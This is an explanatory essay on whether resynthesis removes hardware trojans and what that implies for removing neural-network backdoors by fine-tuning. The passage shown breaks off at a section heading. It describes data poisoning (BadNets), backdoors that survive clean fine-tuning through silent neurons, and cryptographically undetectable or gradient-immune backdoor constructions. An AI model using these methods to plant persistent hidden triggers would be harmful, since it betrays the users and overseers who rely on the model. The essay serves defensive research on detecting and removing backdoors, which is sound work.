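# Does resynthesis remove a hardware trojan, and what does that predict for fine-tuning away a neural-network backdoor?

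## Hardware trojans, neural-network backdoors and how each is removed

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a computer chip, or to the design from which a factory makes the chip, that stays inactive until a rare condition triggers it. A neural-network backdoor is similar, a behaviour hidden in a trained network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. In both cases, the chip or network passes its ordinary tests, and its owner would prefer not to rebuild it from scratch. A chip designer can instead use resynthesis, which means running the suspect circuit through the design software again to get a differently built circuit with the same specified function. A network's owner can use fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on clean data. If resynthesis reliably removed trojans, that would be a reason, though not a very strong one, to expect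 fine-tuning to remove backdoors. If trojans tend to survive resynthesis, the next question is whether backdoors survive fine-tuning for the same reason.

### From code to chip

A chip begins as a specification, a written description of what it should do. Engineers turn the specification into code, usually at register-transfer level, where the code lists the values the chip stores and the rule for updating each one at every clock tick. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other software then positions the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file of geometric shapes. A factory, called a foundry, makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the chip.

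A trojan can enter at any of these steps, and *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, by Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, covers the early ones in detail. A rogue designer can alter the code. Many designs also contain blocks from outside firms, which may arrive as code, a netlist or finished layout with the trojan already in them. An attacker who breaks into a company's network can replace its design software with a doctored copy that adds gates during synthesis. The specification can also be attacked, and it is hard to defend because every later check assumes it is correct. The last of these steps, fabrication, is exposed because most design houses no longer own an advanced factory and so send their layout files and masks through other companies (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026). *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, by Xue, Gu and colleagues (2020), lists seven scenarios in all, including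 testing, distribution and reprogrammable chips.

Polian and colleagues knew of no fully documented case of a foundry inserting a trojan, and one suspected trojan turned out to be an undocumented test feature. Experiments on removal therefore use trojans that researchers made themselves.

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is the condition that sets the trojan off, and the payload is the harmful effect. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) gives about the simplest example possible. Take a signal P somewhere in the circuit and two other signals, T1 and T2. The attacker adds a few gates that invert P whenever T1 and T2 are both 1, so that the rest of the circuit receives

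$$P' = P \oplus (T_1 \wedge T_2)$$

instead of P. (The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊕ flips P if the bracket equals 1.) In every other case P' equals P and the chip works perfectly. If T1 and T2 are each 1 in one clock cycle out of a thousand, independently of each other, the inversion happens about once in a million cycles, and ordinary testing will probably miss it. More elaborate triggers wait for a sequence of events, which they track with a counter.

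*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts trojan payloads into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on, and some add no circuitry. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018) mentions changes to the doping of existing transistors, which a netlist does not show.

How a trojan can be removed depends largely on when it was inserted. Hamlet and colleagues observe that a trojan in a design file is in every chip made from that file. In *TroLL*, Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) distinguish trojans inserted before fabrication from those inserted during it. The earlier ones are in the design files, where a designer can look for them with equivalence checking, which uses software to either prove that two circuits always give the same outputs or find a case where they differ. Trojans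 added by the foundry are not in any file the designer has.

### Three things that "rebuilding" can mean

Resynthesis here takes the suspect netlist itself as input, and it can change the circuit's structure a lot. In *Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking*, a study of an anti-piracy scheme rather than trojans, Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues (2023) ran each circuit through a commercial synthesis tool under 1,080 combinations of settings. Two versions of one small circuit, originally about 1,400 gates, differed only in the timing target but ended up 599 gates and 12 logic levels apart. Yet every version has the same function as the input netlist. In the example above, the input netlist computes P' and not P, so a faithful resynthesis also computes P', unless the software can establish that T1 and T2 are never 1 together or that the inversion never reaches an output. Even then, removal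 isn't guaranteed. In *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) demonstrated trojans that can pass equivalence checking and may remain after synthesis.

Synthesis from a trusted reference design discards the suspect netlist and generates a new one from a version of the circuit trusted to be free of trojans, which the literature calls "golden". The new netlist can contain a trojan only if the reference or the synthesis software was compromised. Such a reference often doesn't exist. A firm that bought a block from a vendor may have only the vendor's version, and if the trojan is in the specification, there is no clean version to start from.

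Fabricating the same layout at another foundry removes anything the first foundry added but reproduces anything already in the layout file. Rebuilding a chip this way therefore provides evidence about the first foundry, but not about the code.

Networks have rough counterparts to all of these. Training a new network from scratch on clean data resembles synthesis from a trusted reference, and copying the weights to another machine resembles making the same layout again. Fine-tuning is closest to resynthesis because it starts from the suspect object. The match is imperfect because resynthesis has to preserve everything the suspect netlist does, including the trojan, while fine-tuning only has to produce good results on clean examples, which never require the payload. This difference alone suggests that fine-tuning should be better at removing a backdoor than resynthesis is at removing a trojan.

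Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) wrote *Fine-Pruning*, an early study of how to remove neural-network backdoors. They came from older work on hardware and software, and were surprised that an automatic method could remove a backdoor. For ordinary software, the only way they knew to reimplement a function was to have a person rewrite it.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Hardware-security researchers have compared neural networks with chips since research on network backdoors began. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagined a firm that buys a trained network the way it might buy a circuit block. (Liu and Srivastava also co-wrote *TroLL*.) They noted that a trojan in either one leaves behaviour correct on the vast majority of inputs and changes it only under a rare condition. But a network makes occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong output doesn't prove tampering,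 and a buyer who lacks the means to train the network has no trusted "golden" version to compare it with. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) drew a similar comparison, writing of a "model supply chain" by analogy with physical products.

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to the neurons before it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error on a set of labelled examples. Anyone who can add examples to that set can therefore influence what the network learns, which is called data poisoning. In the best-known case from *BadNets*, the training set for a traffic-sign detector included stop signs labelled "speed limit", each with a yellow square on it about the size of a Post-it note. The network can get a low error on both these images and ordinary stop signs only if some of its weights come to detect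 the square. *BadNets* reports neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that picks out visual features) that were active only when the square was in the image.

The backdoored detector had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, meaning it classified that share of clean signs correctly, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. A buyer who tested it on clean signs would have noticed nothing. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload occurs, was 90.3%, meaning it mistook that share of stop signs with the yellow square for speed-limit signs. These two measures are now the usual way to report both an attack and its removal. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a common test suite, uses them and two others to score 12 attacks against 16 defences, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned.

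### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning runs the training procedure again from the suspect weights, on clean data only and usually with a smaller step size. Each step changes the weights w by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w E(w, D_{\text{clean}})$$

where E is the average error on the clean examples and α is the step size. A weight moves only if a small change in it would alter the error on some clean example. Liu and colleagues used this fact in *Fine-Pruning* to explain how a backdoor can come through untouched. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. While it outputs zero, small changes to its incoming weights make no difference to anything downstream, and its outgoing weights are multiplying a zero. A neuron that only the trigger activates is silent on every clean example, so fine-tuning leaves its weights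 where they were.

The paper's own results only partly support this argument. Fine-tuning alone cut the backdoor's attack success rate from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign network, from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser, and from 100% to zero in a face recogniser. The silent neurons are clearest in the paper's plots of the face recogniser, so their silence can't fully explain whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Presumably changes elsewhere in that network were enough to break the path from the trigger to the wrong answer.

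### Reading the two numbers

A network can have an ASR above zero with no backdoor left. For *Neural Trojans*, researchers trained ten backdoored networks to read handwritten digits, each with a different digit as the attacker's target output. The trigger was a "4" in a printed computer font. Further training on 12,000 clean images, a fifth of the original number, cut the average ASR from 99.2% to 5.9%. But one network's target was "4", so reading a printed 4 correctly counted as a success for the attacker. That network alone could add up to ten percentage points to the average even if no backdoor remained in any of the ten, so the 5.9% may not reflect any remaining backdoor.

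The same problem turns up where the attacker wants any wrong answer and not a particular one. *Fine-Pruning* then defines ASR as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two A's are the accuracies on triggered and clean inputs. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs and got 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, which makes an ASR of about 18% by this formula. An honest network that went through the same retraining scored 72.7% and 70.2%, or about 3%, because a sticker makes a sign slightly harder to read whether or not there is a backdoor. The relevant figure is the distance between 18 and 3. (It is also a mild test of retraining, since only the last few layers were open to change, and the neurons that detected the trigger sat in the part that stayed fixed.)

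Changes in clean accuracy also need to be compared with those in a network that never had a backdoor. In *Neural Trojans*, further training lowered clean accuracy by about two points in both the backdoored network and one that had never had a backdoor. The loss therefore came from the retraining, and Liu and colleagues suspected that their small clean set was the cause. *TARE* (2026) turns comparison with a never-poisoned twin into a general method. One published defence was reported to improve clean accuracy by 3.4% on a backdoored network. In the twin comparison, the never-poisoned network gained 2.43 points, about two-thirds of what the backdoored one gained, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. With a training schedule that gradually lowers the step size, the twin lost 0.41 points.

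A large accuracy loss in one class can also have little effect on the overall average. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by a quarter of a point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair that reduced ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. More seriously, a network with a low ASR may still be insecure. The paper cites two earlier studies, by Min and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, in which networks with a low ASR after removal still had a backdoor that researchers could bring back.

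### Grades of leftover

No published study seems to have tested the removal of both hardware trojans and neural-network backdoors with the same experimental design. The closest work, such as *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), concerns attacks on chips that run neural networks, where the trojan is in the circuit. Comparing results from the two fields therefore requires a common scale. The scale below is a provisional one made for this comparison, not a standard from either field.

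| Grade | What remains after removal | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Active residue | The original trigger still produces a harmful effect, or the payload runs without it | Apply the trigger, and compare the result with a chip or network that was clean from the start |
| Dormant residue | The original trigger fails, but an altered trigger, an abnormal operating condition or a little retraining brings the payload back | A reactivation test, which is an experiment that tries to bring the payload back |
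| Trace | A measurable leftover that nobody has shown to do anything | A difference in the netlist, the silicon or the weights, with no difference in behaviour to go with it |

Whether a cluster of odd weights counts as a trace or as dormant residue depends partly on how hard researchers have tried to reactivate it. It counts as a trace until someone finds a small amount of retraining that turns it back into a backdoor. Most removal studies stop once the attack success rate (ASR) is low. If a study did not test for reactivation, its report of "no residue" can rule out only active residue.

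## What theory says a rebuilt circuit or a retrained network must keep

Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every permitted input and, for circuits with memory, from every reachable state. In resynthesis, this definition mostly determines what the new circuit must keep. The effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor is harder to derive.

### A trojan on one input in sixteen

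Suppose a circuit with four inputs, a, b, c and d, is specified to output 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c and d are both 1. An attacker adds gates that flip the output only on input 1011 (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1).

| Input abcd | Specified output | Output with trojan | Input abcd | Specified output | Output with trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
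| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 1010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 1011 | 1 | **0** |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 1101 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 1110 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |

A faithful resynthesis has to match all 16 outputs of the suspect netlist, including those the trojan changed, so every resynthesized netlist gives 0 on input 1011. A circuit that gave the correct output of 1 there would not be equivalent to the suspect netlist, and an equivalence checker comparing the two would report the repair as an error.

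The gates, though, may look different afterwards. The attacker's version contains the clean circuit plus some gates that recognise 1011 and flip the output. But the same outputs can be described more briefly as b when a is 1, and "c and d" otherwise. Design software could build this from one AND gate and a selector. No part of that circuit would belong to the trojan alone, so an engineer would have no separate trojan gates to remove. Resynthesis can therefore delete every gate the attacker added and still preserve the trojan's behaviour.

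Sixteen tests are enough to expose this trojan. Real triggers can be much longer. If a trigger is one particular value on 128 input wires, the chance that 10,000 random tests hit it is about

$$\frac{10^4}{2^{128}} \approx \frac{10^4}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-35}.$$

At a billion tests a second, trying every value would take about 10²² years, so testing is unlikely to find the one that triggers the trojan. Resynthesis still preserves the response to that value as strictly as the response to any other, because the software transforms the logic itself and doesn't rely on a sample of tests.

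### Where resynthesis can delete a trojan

A trojan that permitted inputs can trigger survives every equivalence-preserving rewrite. The exceptions involve don't-care conditions, which are combinations of signals that cannot occur or whose result cannot affect any output. The software can assign these combinations whatever output makes the circuit smaller or faster, and this can happen to delete a trojan. Hu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of don't-care condition, and the four-input circuit can illustrate each one if it is placed inside a larger design.

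A satisfiability don't-care is a combination of input values that never reaches the block. Suppose the surrounding logic always sets b to 1 when a is 1. No input with a = 1 and b = 0 arrives, including 1011, so the software can simplify the block to "a, or c and d". This removes the trojan, because the simpler block would output the correct 1 on 1011.

With an observability don't-care, the input combination does occur, but the block's response to it doesn't affect the chip's outputs. Suppose the block's output goes into an AND gate whose other input is b. On 1011, b is 0, so the AND gate gives 0 whatever the block does. The trojan's flip stops at that gate, so the software can remove the trojan without changing any output of the chip.

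An external don't-care comes from the specification. If the four inputs encode a decimal digit, only 0000 to 1001 are permitted, so the specification has no entry for 1011 (eleven). Software given this information can reduce the whole block to "c and d", which again gives 1 on 1011. Hu and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the RSA cipher. An RSA key is always odd, so a designer may leave the circuit's behaviour on even keys unspecified, and an attacker can put a trojan in that unspecified behaviour.

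A netlist defines an output for every input, including inputs the specification doesn't cover. The software can treat those inputs as external don't-cares only if the designer separately supplies the list of permitted inputs. Otherwise, it has to keep the trojan's response to 1011 as part of the function. So a trojan hidden in unspecified behaviour may well survive resynthesis from the netlist.

Satisfiability and observability don't-cares are different because they follow from the netlist itself. They arise where a signal branches and its branches meet again, so even a fully specified circuit has them. Software could in principle find all of them and delete any trojan hidden in them, but guaranteeing this takes too much computation in practice. Exact logic minimisation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as circuits grow. Commercial tools use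 approximate methods instead, and most of these examine one small region of the circuit at a time. In Hu and colleagues' tests, higher optimisation effort tended to delete more of these trojans but didn't always delete all of them.

A netlist is an idealised description of a chip, and a real chip under abnormal operating conditions can produce combinations of signals that its netlist rules out. An attacker can therefore trigger a trojan that the netlist's logic could never set off. Hu and colleagues built such a trojan into a cipher circuit, which encrypted correctly at its normal clock speed and leaked its key only under abnormal conditions. The equivalence checker correctly found no difference between the trojaned and clean designs, since they are logically the same. On the scale used here, such a trojan is dormant residue if it remains after resynthesis.

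Resynthesis neither preserves nor removes a trojan that is not in the netlist, such as altered doping or gates added by a foundry. A chip made from the new netlist is free of the trojan only if nobody makes the same change again during fabrication.

### What clean examples leave open

The average error that fine-tuning reduces is

$$E(w, D_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(N_w(x_i), y_i\big),$$

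where the xᵢ are n clean examples, the yᵢ are their correct labels, N_w(xᵢ) is the network's answer and ℓ measures how wrong that answer is. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the behaviour on triggered inputs doesn't enter the sum. Two networks, one with a backdoor and one without, can have exactly the same error.

In circuit terms, the triggered inputs are a don't-care condition for fine-tuning. Design software uses don't-cares to search for a smaller circuit, which tends to remove unnecessary logic, but plain gradient descent doesn't try to shrink the network. It starts from the backdoored weights, where the clean error is usually already low, and may stop near them.

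Whether the backdoor weakens on the way depends on how the clean examples and the backdoor share the network's weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed this with a first-order approximation, meaning one that treats the error as a straight line over a single small step. Write E_b for the error on triggered inputs when the attacker's chosen output counts as correct, so that a low E_b means a working backdoor. After one clean step of size α,

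$$E_b(w - \alpha \nabla E_{\text{clean}}) \approx E_b(w) - \alpha \, \nabla E_b \cdot \nabla E_{\text{clean}}.$$

The final product is a sum with one term for each weight. A weight that only the backdoor uses has a clean gradient of zero and adds nothing, as with the silent neurons in *Fine-Pruning*. When the clean task and the backdoor share a weight, changing it in the clean step weakens the backdoor if the clean and triggered gradients have opposite signs and strengthens it if they have the same sign. The starting value of E_b also matters, because a backdoor that starts with a very low E_b fails only after a larger rise. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in one of these two factors and found that each factor was associated with a higher attack success rate after fine-tuning.

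The approximation covers one small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands. It is also least informative for a thoroughly trained backdoor, because E_b is then near its minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and the product is tiny regardless of the clean examples. The damage then depends on the curvature of E_b and grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. A short, gentle fine-tuning run would therefore do very little, and moving the weights further would do disproportionately more.

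*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports an experiment consistent with this. Clean error fell steadily along the path from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones, but the backdoor still worked throughout. The experiment used all the available clean samples, so a shortage of data does not explain why the backdoor survived. The backdoor's error rose as the weights moved further from their starting point, and they could do so without hurting clean performance.

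There is one setting in which clean fine-tuning provably works. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, assumed that the error is strongly convex, which means that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. Clean training then leads to that point from any start, including a backdoored one. If the attacker poisoned a share ρ of the training data, the number of steps needed to come within a tolerance ε of the clean solution is

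$$\frac{\rho \, \gamma_b}{\varepsilon \, \big(\rho \sigma_b + (1-\rho)\sigma_c\big)},$$

where σ_b and σ_c are lower limits on the curvature of the backdoor error and the clean error, and γ_b is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the backdoor error can change. If the two σ's are equal, the number of steps is proportional to ρ, so poisoning 10% of the data instead of 1% makes removal take ten times as long. Li and colleagues also showed that a large step size at the start speeds it up.

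Unlike a bowl, a deep network's error surface has many low points, some with the backdoor and some without, and the clean error may be equally low at all of them. The theorem of Li and colleagues applies when clean data determine the weights completely, leaving no don't-cares. At the other extreme are the silent neurons, whose weights clean data don't constrain at all. Most real cases are presumably somewhere in between, so experiments have to settle whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

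### Backdoors built to escape detection

A clever enough attacker doesn't have to rely on the fine-tuning gradient happening to leave the backdoor intact. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval network. They asked whether the firm could keep secret control over the network's decisions, whatever checks the bank ran.

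Their first theorem concerns a bank with black-box access, meaning it can only submit inputs and read the answers. The theorem assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The trigger is in effect a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An engineer who reads a netlist may be able to recover a fixed 128-bit trigger from its gates, but forging a signature remains infeasible even for someone who has the entire network. That person might still notice that the network contains a signature check, and the theorem does not rule this out.

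Goldwasser and colleagues found that the bank could not disrupt most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor by running further gradient descent. The bank's examples contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks signatures stays inactive on all of them and its derivatives are zero. The argument about silent neurons applies again, but here cryptography ensures that no clean example activates them by accident.

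They also proved a much more general result. For any network N, there is a network N′ that computes the same function, has one more layer, is larger by at most a constant factor, and has zero gradient for every loss computed from its outputs. Gradient descent therefore never changes N′. The proof builds redundancy into N′ so that changing any one weight alone doesn't affect the output.

The general result has three limitations when applied to ordinary fine-tuning. The gradient of N′ is zero for all its weights, so further training cannot improve its clean performance either, and a bank that tried to adapt it to new data would soon notice. The proof also uses units that switch abruptly between on and off, while most trainable networks use units with graded outputs. Finally, it covers only changes driven by the gradient of such a loss, so it doesn't apply to pruning, random noise or penalties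 on large weights, which can change many weights together. The theorem still rules out any general guarantee that clean gradient descent removes backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main theorems concern white-box access, where the bank can read every weight and all the training data. They cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. The dishonest firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. The proof for one kind of network relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), whose assumed hardness also supports encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other relies on a statistical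 problem called sparse PCA.

The proofs don't establish both protections for the same backdoor. The persistence proof covers backdoors that someone reading the weights might spot, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could survive gradient descent.

Later work has both weakened and extended the white-box results. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the secret key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as good as the attacker's, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies another limit. The 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution to define what a clean network looks like, and a pre-trained network's weights have no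 known distribution.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the formal guarantee to modern convolutional and transformer networks. In one test, the backdoored network classified triggered pictures of ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. The backdoored network was also about three points less accurate overall (91% against 94%), which a buyer might notice if they had a clean version to compare it with.

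Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks and is stronger in one respect. Backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same statistical distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The conditions are fairly restrictive. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also unusual in that it makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

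This partly answers the question about persistence, although Bogdanov and colleagues don't put it that way. If two inputs are almost identical after the first layer, retraining the later layers cannot separate them much as long as those layers stay within the stated limits. The backdoor would therefore survive, but only because the theorem assumes that the first layer, which contains the backdoor, is frozen. The theorem does not cover retraining the first layer as well.

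### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed. They compare removal to washing hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (like hours on a clock, which restart after 12) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u's cancel. Each of the three calls uses a random input and fails at most 15% of the time, so the calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody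 knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

*Oblivious Defense* applies the same idea to networks. The defender estimates the correct output for a suspicious input from the network's outputs on other, random inputs. An attacker can corrupt a few chosen inputs without spoiling the network's overall accuracy, but random queries will mostly miss them. The defense succeeds only if the repaired output is essentially the same as one from a clean source that the defender fixed in advance, regardless of which sufficiently accurate network the attacker supplied.

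The proofs make assumptions about the correct answers and the data, but not about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender must also check that the network is accurate on average, which takes little work. One theorem requires the correct answer to be close to a linear function of the inputs. The method chooses two random points on a line through the suspicious input, extrapolates from the network's outputs there, repeats this and takes the median. It needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear function of n variables from scratch takes a number of samples at least proportional to n. But extrapolation magnifies errors. With 1,000 input variables, the network's error on most inputs must be at most 1/20,000 of the error that the defender will finally accept. The attacker can still control the answer within that final margin. A version for polynomials works similarly, with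 errors that grow much faster as the degree rises.

Another theorem covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that are close to a sum of a few strong patterns, including shallow decision trees. The method queries the suspect network to find which patterns matter, measures their strengths again on trusted data and builds a new model from the results. The attacker cannot hide a strong pattern or add a false one without making the network noticeably inaccurate. This is much closer to synthesis from a trusted reference than to fine-tuning, because the new model keeps only the list of patterns from the old one, and a network without a backdoor would have produced the same list.

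All of these theorems also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their range, which is far from true of photographs or text. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because no method can be more efficient than training from scratch for every possible kind of data. If coin tosses decided the correct labels, for example, a network's answers on other inputs would not help predict the correct label for a given input. They left open whether real data have enough structure for the approach, and whether reading the weights would help.

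Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion from a different set-up in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker picks the input while nature determines the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function as well, but required the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against such a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic computing limits, defence is easier than learning, except that it is impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings cannot be read from its code. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so this exception may matter in practice, though it doesn't follow that ordinary poisoning produces obfuscated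 backdoors.

### Five predictions

The following predictions are inferred from the theory for this comparison and do not appear in any of these papers. The experiments on chips and networks can provide evidence for or against them.

1. Removal judged only by normal behaviour leaves what that behaviour does not constrain. A clean-looking circuit or network may therefore still contain dormant residue. For networks this is a tendency and not a certainty, because clean gradients sometimes damage a backdoor by accident. The prediction fails if fine-tuned networks with a low attack success rate also regularly pass reactivation tests.

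2. Trigger and payload can be removed separately. A trojan or backdoor needs both a part that recognises the trigger and a part that produces the harmful effect, and breaking the connection between them is enough to stop it. Fine-tuning could break the connection and leave the trigger-detecting neurons in place, in which case a little retraining might restore it. Resynthesis is less likely to leave such fragments, since design software routinely deletes gates that no longer affect any output.

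3. Stronger rewriting removes more and risks more damage. More optimisation effort should delete more trojans behind don't-care conditions, and moving the weights further should weaken more backdoors. The damage should mostly appear in networks and in circuits from which someone has cut suspect logic, because a correct resynthesis preserves the intended function as strictly as it preserves the trojan.

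4. Knowing the trojan or having a trusted reference makes removal far more complete. In the four-input example, the suspect netlist alone doesn't reveal that the output on 1011 is wrong, while the specification settles it at once. For networks, examples of the trigger with correct labels, or reliable knowledge of what the correct answers look like, should help in the same way.

5. Changes made below the level being rewritten survive. Resynthesis cannot correct altered doping, and fine-tuning changes only the weights, so it should not remove a backdoor that is part of a network's fixed structure, as *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) found in one test.

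## Experiments on whether synthesis software deletes trojans

Synthesis software could in principle delete any trojan whose trigger condition is impossible under the netlist's logic, but no practical tool is guaranteed to find all such conditions. The most direct experiment on the question is by Hu and colleagues, who measured how many of these trojans ordinary optimisation deletes.

The researchers started with eleven public benchmark circuits of 446 to 12,625 gates. They searched each circuit for don't-care conditions using a solver, a program that finds input values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. They put about 10,000 small trojans behind these conditions and used the solver to confirm that every circuit with trojans was equivalent to the clean original. They then optimised the circuits with ABC, an open-source synthesis program, at several levels of effort, and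 used the solver again to check which trojans remained.

Some of the trojans used a satisfiability don't-care as their trigger, which is a combination of signals that never occurs. The rest used an observability don't-care, a combination that does occur but under which the trojan's effect cannot reach any output. The table lists these as satisfiability trojans and observability trojans, with counts for C6288, a multiplier and the largest of the eleven circuits.

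| Optimisation of C6288 | Satisfiability trojans left | Observability trojans left |
|---|---|---|
| None (as inserted) | 1,947 | 1,006 |
| Standard script, lowest effort | 915 | 857 |
| Standard script, medium effort | 394 | 832 |
| Standard script, highest effort | 73 | 848 |
| Strongest don't-care optimisation | 0 | 372 |

In the multiplier, the satisfiability trojans fit the prediction that more synthesis effort deletes more trojans. The observability trojans hardly respond to the three standard scripts, and more than a third survive the strongest setting, which specifically targets don't-cares. This is plausibly because software can recognise an observability don't-care only by following a signal through the gates after it, and a multiplier has long chains of gates. Across the eleven circuits, the strongest setting deleted all 6,510 satisfiability trojans but left 621 of the 3,631 observability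 trojans.

Those 621 survivors are probably less serious than they sound, because an observability trojan cannot change any output as long as the circuit behaves as its netlist describes. Hu and colleagues suggest it could waste power or leak information through extra switching, but they demonstrated neither, so the survivors count as traces on the scale used here. The trojan they did show to be harmful was a satisfiability trojan.

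A higher-effort script doesn't always delete more trojans, either. In a circuit called C7552, 31 of 566 satisfiability trojans survived the medium-effort script, but 564 survived the highest-effort one. In the circuit i10, all 537 survived the two lower-effort scripts, but only 8 survived the highest-effort one. Another ABC command, which considers alternative structures for the same logic, left only 10 of 5,407 satisfiability trojans in nine of the circuits but deleted just one of the 1,103 in C7552 and i10. This suggests that whether a trojan survived depended mostly on which circuit it was in and how the command handled that circuit. The experiment is therefore closer to eleven independent observations than to 10,000, and its percentages aren't a general survival rate.

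### Why the tools disagree

Hu and colleagues also ran one of the C6288 trojans through several other synthesis tools. Ten of the 14 combinations of tool and settings kept the trojan, and four deleted it. Two of the four used ABC's stronger optimisations. The other two used tools for programmable chips, and those tools deleted the trojan only when they flattened the design.

Engineers build large designs out of modules, and a synthesis tool may optimise each module separately. Suppose two output signals of one module are never both 1, and a second module contains gates that act only when both are 1. Those gates are useless, but the tool can't determine this from the second module alone. Flattening removes the boundaries between modules, so the tool can trace the two signals to their source and delete the gates.

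Design Compiler, a commercial tool for custom chips, kept the trojan even when the design was flattened. Hu and colleagues attribute this to having already run the benchmark circuits through Design Compiler before inserting the trojans, so there was presumably little left for the tool to improve. A firm that buys a finished netlist from a vendor and resynthesises it may well have the same problem.

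All of these benchmark circuits were combinational, meaning they had no memory, because complete equivalence checking is easier to automate for such circuits. Most real chips have memory, and synthesis can then change the don't-care conditions themselves. Dai and Yavuz (2021), in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, studied state machines, which are circuits that move step by step between numbered states. One of their examples, an audio-compression circuit, stores its state in three bits, which allow eight states, but it uses only six. The gates still have to do something if a fault produces one of the other two, and in this design they send the machine back to its idle state. Dai and Yavuz point out that a synthesis tool may add such transitions or reorganise the states altogether. A designer who has checked the code therefore has to check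 the netlist as well, and would have to check it again after every resynthesis.

The survival counts have other limits. Hu and colleagues designed their trojans to be hard to delete, so ordinary trojans behind don't-cares might survive less often. The software was also run only to optimise the circuit, with no information that it was infected. A defender who suspected a trojan of this type could flatten the design, choose the strongest settings and run several tools in turn, and would probably delete more. On the other hand, the search covered only don't-care conditions between signals that meet at the same gate. Hu and colleagues expect far more of these conditions between signals that are further apart, and local optimisation is less likely to find those.

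Even so, the experiment covers only the cases where synthesis can succeed, since a trojan that permitted inputs can trigger survives any faithful resynthesis.

### Silent at normal speed

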